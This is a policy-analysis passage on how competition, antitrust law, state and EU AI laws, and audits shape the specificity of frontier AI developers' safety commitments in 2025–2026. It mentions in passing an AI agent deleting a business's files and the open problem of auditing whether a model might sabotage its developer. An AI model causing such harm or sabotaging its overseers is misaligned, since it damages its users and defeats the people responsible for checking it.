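Williams and Freund pointed out that Anthropic's policy used to be strict unless rivals were lax, and is now modest unless rivals are strict or Anthropic clearly leads. The two policies can lead to the same conduct when everyone knows what rivals are doing, but not when the evidence about them is unclear.

This matters most in the assurance game. Suppose two companies want to be strict together, but neither can tell what the other is doing. Both would be strict and get 4 points under the old kind of policy, but under the new kind both would be flexible and get 2. Each company would be following its new policy, and might later cite the other's flexibility as proof that strictness wasn't possible.

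The new policy is better for the company if its rival is unwilling to hold back. Under the old policy, the company would hold back until it had good evidence that the rival was lax, and until then it would get 1 point instead of 2. Anyone who shares Karnofsky's opinion of the other developers should therefore prefer the new policy, while a reader who believes what Hassabis said at the World Economic Forum has more reason to regret the change.

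Anthropic could have reduced this problem by asking for less evidence. For example, it could promise to match any competitor that lets an outside evaluator confirm its safeguards, without waiting to learn about the other competitors. Williams and Freund think that Anthropic's existing promise to try to match better safeguards of similar cost could encourage a race to the top. But the cost condition excludes the hardest cases, because a company needs little persuasion to adopt a better safeguard that costs no more.

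### Copying upwards and downwards

Competition seems to lead companies to promise more in some cases and less in others. The best evidence that it leads them to promise more is that eleven other companies published frameworks after Anthropic did. But governments also played a part, and it is hard to tell how many of these companies would have written one just because Anthropic had.

A clearer case came in September 2026, when Amodei called for developers to slow down and committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, who are outside experts with access to a company's internal work. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged to match this commitment. Nobody had required either company to do so. If Fudenberg and Koh are right about hidden progress, embedded evaluators would also make later promises easier to trust. But a company gives up much less by pledging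 to admit evaluators than by pledging to wait for them to finish their work.

The evidence of downward pressure is also suggestive. Three leading developers adopted or widened escape clauses within about six months. Anthropic broadened its clause in October 2024, Google DeepMind made its protocols depend on other developers in February 2025, and OpenAI added its clause about rivals that April. They may have copied one another or responded separately to the same increase in competition.

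Zhu's tally of weakened commitments doesn't show what caused the changes, so it can't show whether Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its safety framework led other companies to loosen theirs. To test for copying, a researcher could check whether companies loosen a clause more often in the six months after a rival loosens the same clause than in other periods.

So far, companies have matched each other's stronger commitments mainly on documents and access, which are relatively easy to provide. They have weakened commitments on delays and security against states, which are very burdensome. One would expect this if companies want to look as responsible as their rivals but fear falling behind them.

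### Proposals to slow down in 2026

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to Fudenberg and Koh, it urged the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow frontier AI development. The signatories didn't ask their own employers to stop. In terms of the assurance game, they wanted a way for each side to confirm that the others had slowed down too.

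In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei argued that slowing the growth of capabilities could add a year or two for safety research and testing. ANI's report lists three steps in his plan: embedded evaluators, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon expressed support. Critics, including the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz and the writer Cory Doctorow, had warned that government intervention could mostly protect the profits of established companies.

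The most concrete joint result was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed with the president on 29 September. The companies agreed to internal controls, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. Gan points out that the accord contains no penalties and doesn't mention how fast companies develop AI. In Gan's model, it therefore wouldn't slow the race, though its audits could reduce risk by improving safety work.

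At the end of November, Anthropic announced that it would wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones. The evaluator pledge and the accord were more than the industry had agreed on a year earlier, but apparently no developer had agreed to limit its speed on the condition that the others did the same.

The gap between this wait and the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommended roughly indicates what Anthropic thinks it can commit to alone. Amodei presumably believes the longer wait would be safer, since he recommends it, and Anthropic would have had less reason to choose the shorter one if it had expected its rivals to follow.

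### Antitrust law

Even developers that trust one another may hesitate to agree on a slower pace, because US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Courts usually treat an agreement to limit output as illegal without considering its benefits. They judge many other forms of cooperation under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits against the harm to competition. A court might see a joint pause as either a limit on output or a safety standard, so it is unclear which test would apply.

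Felstead argues that this uncertainty can discourage cooperation even if the companies would win in court. Anthropic made a similar complaint in 2024, when it asked regulators to explain what safety coordination the law allows. That same year, the agencies withdrew their joint guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which had been in place since 2000.

The antitrust risk depends on what the companies agree to do. Felstead lists joint safety tests, incident reports, shared computing power for safety work and an agreed pause when a model crosses certain thresholds. Unlike joint testing, an agreed pause directly affects what customers can buy, and companies that exchanged release dates to arrange it would also be sharing commercially sensitive information. Gan notes that the Justice Department already judges some research ventures and standards bodies under the rule of reason, and that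 an agreement on the pace of research differs from one on prices. But Gan doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless. A law firm that Gan cites says even the accord's regular meetings on standards may raise antitrust concerns.

Antitrust rules give companies a reason to put conditional promises in their own frameworks. If Anthropic announces on its own that it will match a competitor's safeguards, it hasn't made an agreement with anyone. The legal risk rises if two companies work out matching clauses together, and US regulators have sometimes acted against a company just for inviting a rival to collude. Separate announcements are therefore the legally safest way to coordinate, but they are also one of the least effective, because a company on its own can't negotiate the shared starting date or inspections that would make the promises reliable.

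Antitrust law explains only part of the companies' caution. It has never prevented a developer from promising to delay its own model, or from giving an outside evaluator the information rivals would need to trust the promise.

### When competition rewards safety

Competition can also make companies safer. If an AI agent deletes a business's files, the business will look for a better agent, and a developer known for such accidents will lose sales. This works if customers themselves suffer from the accidents, can tell which product is safer, and can switch to it.

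In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) studies when insurers can make companies more careful. He finds that market forces already give companies a fairly good reason to prevent accidents that harm their customers, but much less reason to prevent catastrophes that harm other people. A customer who uses a model to write software has little reason to pay more because the same model refuses to help someone else make a pathogen. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in finding gaps that insurance could fill, but the distinction between harm to customers and harm to others doesn't depend on insurance.

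A catastrophe would also damage companies that didn't cause it. Trout compares this to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which hurt the whole industry's reputation. Each developer therefore has a reason to want its rivals to take precautions, but also to leave that work to them.

In Gan's model, if every lab published its capability research immediately, none could get ahead by going faster, and they would all slow to the pace a common rule would set. This result shows that labs race because they can keep a lead, so a promise to share advances could in principle reduce the pressure to race as much as a promise to delay them. In practice, companies publish late or not at all, and foreign rivals and criminals could also use the findings.

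Safety frameworks deal mainly with the catastrophic risks that customers notice least. Any reward for a demanding promise about biological weapons or automated research therefore has to come from recruits, investors or governments that care about people other than the customer.

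## How law and outside audits change the incentive to be specific

Governments can make a company answer for risks to people who will never be its customers. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all passed laws under which large developers write safety frameworks. But California's law, the only one of the three American laws in force in December 2026, mostly holds a company to whatever it has chosen to promise, so a company that promises more has more ways to break the law.

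### Fines for breaking one's own rules

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that earn more than $500m a year and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights and the risks of using models internally. If a company fails to comply with its own framework, only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which is up to $1m per violation, depending on severity.

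SB 53 may discourage developers from making specific promises, because vague ones are harder to break. Suppose one developer promises to test each new model for cyber abilities within 30 days of finishing its training, and another promises to test "as appropriate". If both test a model after 45 days, they have run the same risk, but only the first has broken the law. This incentive is an inference from the law's text, and it's hard to know how much it has influenced anyone, because companies don't publish the clauses their lawyers removed from drafts.

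SB 53's treatment of honest mistakes also discourages specific commitments. The law exempts a false statement about catastrophic risk if the company made it reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such exemption for failing to comply with a framework. Even a careful company will sometimes miss a commitment, as Anthropic did when it finished a round of evaluations three days late. If a framework contains ten precise duties, and the company has an independent 2 per cent chance of missing each one in a year, it has an 18 per cent chance of at least one violation. With 50 duties, the chance is 64 per cent. The Attorney General may ignore small lapses, but a cautious lawyer won't count on it. The law also doesn't specify how to count violations, so a company that promises to monitor every training run and misses 40 of them may have committed one violation or 40.

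The maximum fine of $1m is small for these companies. A company at the law's revenue threshold takes in that much in about 17 hours. A leading developer with annual sales of $50bn, a round number used for illustration, would take it in every ten and a half minutes. Public figures for these companies are often annualised estimates, but even with a fifth of those sales, the fine would equal less than an hour's sales. In the earlier example, where a recognised breach cost a company $1bn, the fine would add 0.1%.

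A lawsuit could hurt a company much more than the fine. The state would publish its accusation, the company might have to hand over internal messages, and investors or customers could use what was revealed against it. SB 53 also makes a breach more likely to be discovered. It protects employees who work on serious safety risks if they report a suspected violation to the Attorney General, and it requires large developers to give them a way to report concerns internally and anonymously. These provisions make a precise promise more credible, but also riskier for the company to write.

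According to an analysis for the California Legislature, amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10m to $1m and added the exemption for good-faith statements. Under the higher maximum, companies would have had more reason to keep their promises but also to avoid making them.

Under SB 53, a company can still get out of a promise by changing it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, points out in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that a developer can discard a commitment by publishing an updated policy. The developer must publish its reasons, but nobody has to approve them. Anthropic, which supported the law, says it ensures that companies can't abandon commitments "quietly". Both descriptions are accurate. SB 53 deters a company from rewriting a promise about as much as having to explain the change would embarrass it.

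### Publication, content and adequacy

SB 53 specifies the subjects a framework must cover and requires the company to publish it, but doesn't set a standard for what the company does about each subject. Americans for Responsible Innovation gives the example of a company writing that it does essentially nothing about these risks because it doesn't think they matter. The law firm Akerman uses the phrase "buyer beware" for a similar transparency requirement in Illinois, which leaves the public and others to judge what a company publishes.

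New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act copies much of the California text, but a small change in wording could matter. The governor signed an amendment to the act, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, on 27 March 2026. It requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, where the California law says "approaches". Failing to publish a compliant document is a violation, so New York could in principle fine a company for being too vague. A court would have to decide how much detail is enough, unless the state does so first. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a new office in the Department of Financial Services can make rules under the act.

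An earlier version in the New York State Senate went further and required "appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm". This adequacy standard applies to the company's conduct whatever its framework promises. It largely reverses the incentive, because a company that wrote little could still be liable, while one that had written a detailed framework and followed it would have evidence to show a court. The amended act omits this duty. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* adds that the maximum penalties fell from $10m to $1m for a first violation and from $30m to $3m for later ones.

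California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a demanding AI safety bill, in 2024. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks, finds that the most demanding American proposals failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. If legislators mostly adopt what companies already do, one company's voluntary commitments may become legal duties for all. That could appeal to a developer that already meets them and deter one that isn't sure it can.

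The European Union comes closest to regulating both what a safety framework must contain and whether it is adequate. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the accompanying Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to do this. A company that signs the Code's safety and security chapter must define measurable risk tiers based on what its models can do, describe the safeguards for each tier, and explain how it decides that the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also estimate when its models will reach the next tier. On paper, a company could not meet these requirements for long by promising safeguards "as appropriate".

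Signing the Code is voluntary, but the duties in the AI Act apply anyway. In 2025 Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the duties with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. For the company with $50bn in sales, 3 per cent would be $1.5bn, or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. The Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine, which gives a company some reason to make them. But a company sends its full framework to the Commission's AI Office, and the public may see only a summary. The Code therefore gives companies more reason to be specific with regulators than with recruits or critics.

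According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 7 July 2026. The law borrows many of its duties from California and New York and adds a yearly independent audit. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September, also provides for an outside auditor, but as a voluntary promise.

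| Law or agreement | What it fixes | Who checks | Maximum penalty | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | Publication, and compliance with the company's own text | Attorney General | $1m per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same, with a framework written "in detail" | A new state office and the Attorney General | $1m, then $3m | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
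| Illinois' SB 315 | Much the same as California, plus an audit | An outside auditor and the state | $1m, then $3m | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Minimum content, and a duty to reduce risk | European Commission | 3% of turnover or €15m | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| White House accord | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | The auditor | None | Signed in September 2026 |

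The American laws may not last in their current form. CSIS describes a December 2025 executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and March 2026 White House recommendations for a federal law that would override them. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. A company deciding how much to promise this year therefore can't be sure which law will later apply to its promises.

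### Two frameworks in one company

Anthropic has responded by separating its legal promises from its voluntary ones. On 19 December 2025 it published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and other regulations. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that Anthropic was the first major AI company to detail its compliance plans. The RSP remained voluntary, and Anthropic said it would reflect what the company believed best practice should be, even where that went beyond or differed from the law.

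Anthropic says in the RSP that it wants to keep the document focused on its most important measures against catastrophic risk and not expand it to cover every obligation. This is sensible, because a policy that had to satisfy three states and the EU would be long and hard to change. But keeping the RSP separate from the compliance framework also has a legal advantage. If only the compliance framework counts under SB 53, Anthropic can break a promise in the RSP without failing to comply with its "own frontier AI framework". This could affect how Anthropic's lawyers read the next draft, even if Anthropic didn't intend it.

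The separation may not be complete. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", which fits the RSP quite well. The Attorney General could argue that a company can't choose which of its published protocols the law covers. The company would reply that the law requires "a" framework covering ten subjects and that it has published one. The ban on misleading statements is broader and covers anything a company says about how it manages catastrophic risk. Anthropic could therefore face a penalty for falsely claiming to have followed the RSP, even if breaching the RSP carried no penalty.

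The two documents no longer cover the same dangers. Anthropic said in December 2025 that its compliance framework covered cyberattacks and radiological and nuclear threats. Two months later, Anthropic removed these from the voluntary RSP. The compliance framework therefore covers more dangers, but if Nathan Calvin, the critic of Anthropic's draft federal bill, is right, the RSP makes firmer promises.

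Much of the work behind these documents still overlaps, so one team can presumably gather the evidence for all of them. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic's Risk Reports contain broadly the information that companies must give California about internal use and the EU about their models. But someone considering a job at Anthropic will probably read the RSP, while a prosecutor will start with the compliance framework. If a company can earn trust with its safety policy and limit its liability with a separate compliance framework, that trust depends on promises the law may not enforce.

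A researcher could fairly easily study this across the industry by listing the subjects that each company covers in both its legal and its voluntary documents, then recording which document has the firmer wording on each. If the legal text is consistently softer, that would be evidence that penalties discourage detail, though companies might also use the voluntary text for ambitions that nobody could reasonably enforce.

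OpenAI called its safety framework's wording ambiguous in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. If California treats that framework as the one that counts under SB 53, a court could decide what the wording means. The Attorney General would still have to decide that a penalty of at most $1m per violation made the case worth bringing, and OpenAI would have a better defence than a company whose framework was clear.

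### Why lawyers prefer "may" to "will"

A promise can create liability even if no AI law mentions it. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive practices, meaning claims or omissions likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. Since the late 1990s, it has used this power against companies that broke their own privacy policies. A developer that promises customers it will delete certain data, or will not release a model without a particular test, could face similar action if it breaks the promise. Proving that a safety promise influenced customers would probably be harder, because most never read the framework.

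Investors can also sue over misleading statements, and American courts often treat vague ones as too general to rely on. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Hewlett-Packard, whose chief executive had broken the company's ethics code, partly because the court regarded the code as aspirational. After an explosion killed 29 people at a mine owned by the coal company Massey Energy, investors sued over its statements about safety, which included a published injury rate, and in 2012 a court let the claim proceed. A company therefore takes less legal risk by saying "we are committed to safety" than by publishing a number.

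The promise "We will test every model before release" becomes false the first time someone misses a test. A lawyer can protect the company by changing "will" to "may", which makes the sentence true whatever happens. The lawyer wouldn't notice any harm from the change, because any lost trust shows up in recruitment or in dealings with regulators.

The word "may" doesn't always protect a company, however. In 2021 an appeals court allowed a suit to proceed that accused Alphabet, Google's parent, of presenting a security problem as a possibility when it already knew of one. Securities law therefore pushes companies to be specific about what has happened but cautious about what they will do. This may help explain why Anthropic could tell investors that it had met its research threshold while promising very little about what would follow. This legal pressure is also consistent with Karnofsky's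 preference for reports over commitments, although he gives other reasons for that preference.

A developer preparing to sell shares to the public has particular reason to check every statement about what it will do, both in its safety framework and in anything else it has signed. US law protects many forward-looking statements if a company adds proper warnings, but this protection doesn't cover initial public offerings. The White House accord has no penalties of its own, but the companies publicly agreed to have an outside auditor. If one of them falsely told investors that it had one, the claim would be specific enough to create legal risk.

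### What an auditor can check

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois audit requirement as part of a shift from disclosure to verification. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, an earlier version of SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits of whether developers followed their own protocols, and allowed time for the new industry of AI auditors to grow. CSIS reports that legislators added this requirement in July 2025 and later removed it, and that New York dropped a similar one after fierce opposition.

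The Illinois audit begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. According to Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, the auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes, and must report whether the company has "substantially complied". An earlier version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also requires the auditor to describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, recommend improvements, and explain how it did the audit. Under that version, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The company may forbid copying or note-taking and require the auditor to work on its premises.

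An auditor with access to every file still needs a clear standard to check them against, and a phrase such as "may be reviewed" does not provide one. In the earlier example, the facts of a breach came out 60% of the time. If an audit raised this to 95%, the chance of recognising a breach would rise by 35 percentage points under the precise wording but by only about six under the vague wording. A company that expects an audit in 2028 therefore has more reason to remove precise clauses in 2027, unless the law also sets a minimum for what the framework must contain.

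The earlier Illinois text partly avoids this by requiring a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls, including whether senior staff have real power to carry out the framework. An auditor can ask who has the authority to stop a release and whether they have ever done so, even if the framework doesn't mention it. This assessment may be the most useful part of the audit, because financial auditors already know how to examine internal controls, but there is no accepted method for auditing a claim that a model is unlikely to sabotage its developer.

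Anthropic and OpenAI have pledged to host embedded evaluators. An auditor arrives once a year and checks documents against written commitments, whereas an embedded evaluator can watch decisions as people make them and report plain facts, such as that monitoring covered 60 per cent of training runs, without showing that anyone broke a promise. Embedded evaluators therefore depend less on how precisely commitments are worded and more on the terms of their access. An evaluator who needs permission to publish, or whom the company can dismiss, may learn a great deal but tell the public very little. METR had a useful protection when it reviewed Anthropic's August report, because it could disclose that Anthropic had removed something.

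Karnofsky's reasons for delaying mandatory review included the risk of an unreasonable verdict and the scarcity of impartial reviewers. The Illinois audit addresses the first worry fairly well because the auditor judges whether the company followed its rules, not whether the risk is acceptable. This makes the verdict less dangerous to the company but also less informative. On scarcity, Williams and Freund report Anthropic's argument that no well-established organisations exist for this work. They reply that committing to use such organisations would help create them, since founders and funders would know there would be customers. Illinois has in effect made that commitment for every large developer, with nearly 18 months' notice.

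### Who chooses and pays

Under the earlier Illinois text, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. It can't make payment depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. But an auditor who wants to be rehired next year still has a reason to be lenient. The rules also don't forbid the personal ties that worry Karnofsky, although the auditor has to disclose conflicts of interest.

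There is good evidence that the way auditors are chosen, paid and checked affects how truthfully they report. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues describe a two-year experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

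The same method could work for AI developers. A state could charge them a fee, keep a list of qualified auditors and randomly assign one to each company. New York already plans to divide the cost of its new office among large developers. But the Gujarat auditors measured smoke against a numerical limit, so a second inspector could show that the first was wrong. Even an auditor whom nobody can pressure can't find a breach of a commitment to act "as appropriate". Random assignment would also make conflicts of interest hard to avoid, because there are only a handful of developers and few qualified auditors.

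### Ways to reward detail

The most direct remedy is a law requiring each framework to name the person who can stop a release, set a deadline for each evaluation and state which safeguards follow from which threshold. A vague framework would then be unlawful, so vagueness would no longer be the safe choice. Karnofsky's objection is stronger against a law than against a company's own policy, because a legislature takes longer to correct a mistake. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants a federal agency to update the requirements. A cautious law would begin with governance, where Stelling and colleagues found that good practice already exists, and leave capability thresholds to the companies for now. The danger is that companies will fill in the required fields the way Ontario's hospitals filled in their checklists.

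A safe harbour protects a company from penalties if it meets certain conditions. One Illinois General Assembly bill would treat a developer with a suitable safety protocol as compliant if it agreed to be bound by the EU's requirements or made an agreement with a federal agency. That would reward a company for accepting detailed text written by someone else, and save it from writing several versions. A narrower safe harbour could cover honest lapses, so that a company would face no penalty if it disclosed a missed deadline within 30 days and corrected it. Anthropic would then not have been penalised for its three-day delay, and would have had no legal reason to avoid setting the deadline. But a company might come to treat disclosure as permission to miss deadlines, so the protection would have to end after repeated lapses or when a lapse caused real danger.

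Legislators could also penalise vagueness. New York's "in detail" requirement is a start, and its new office could publish examples of clauses that fail it. A stronger measure would borrow the contract-law rule that courts may read an unclear term against the party that wrote it. If a developer didn't make clear whether a safeguard was mandatory, it would then have to treat the safeguard as mandatory. This rule would have favoured the critics in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. Companies might respond by making clearer but weaker promises, which would at least be easier to criticise. Courts are also reluctant to penalise anyone for breaking an unclear rule, so this approach would probably work better for ordering developers to fix the text than for fining them.

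An adequacy standard would give companies the strongest reason to be specific, because a company would have to show that it had been careful. Companies object that after a disaster a judge would decide in hindsight what had been reasonable, and that lawyers could still quote a company's unkept promises against it. Both objections have some force. The second would be weaker if courts presumed that a company had acted reasonably when it followed its published framework, and presumed nothing either way when it departed from a clause stricter than the law required. The legislature would then have to set minimum content for frameworks in order to decide which ones qualify for the presumption.
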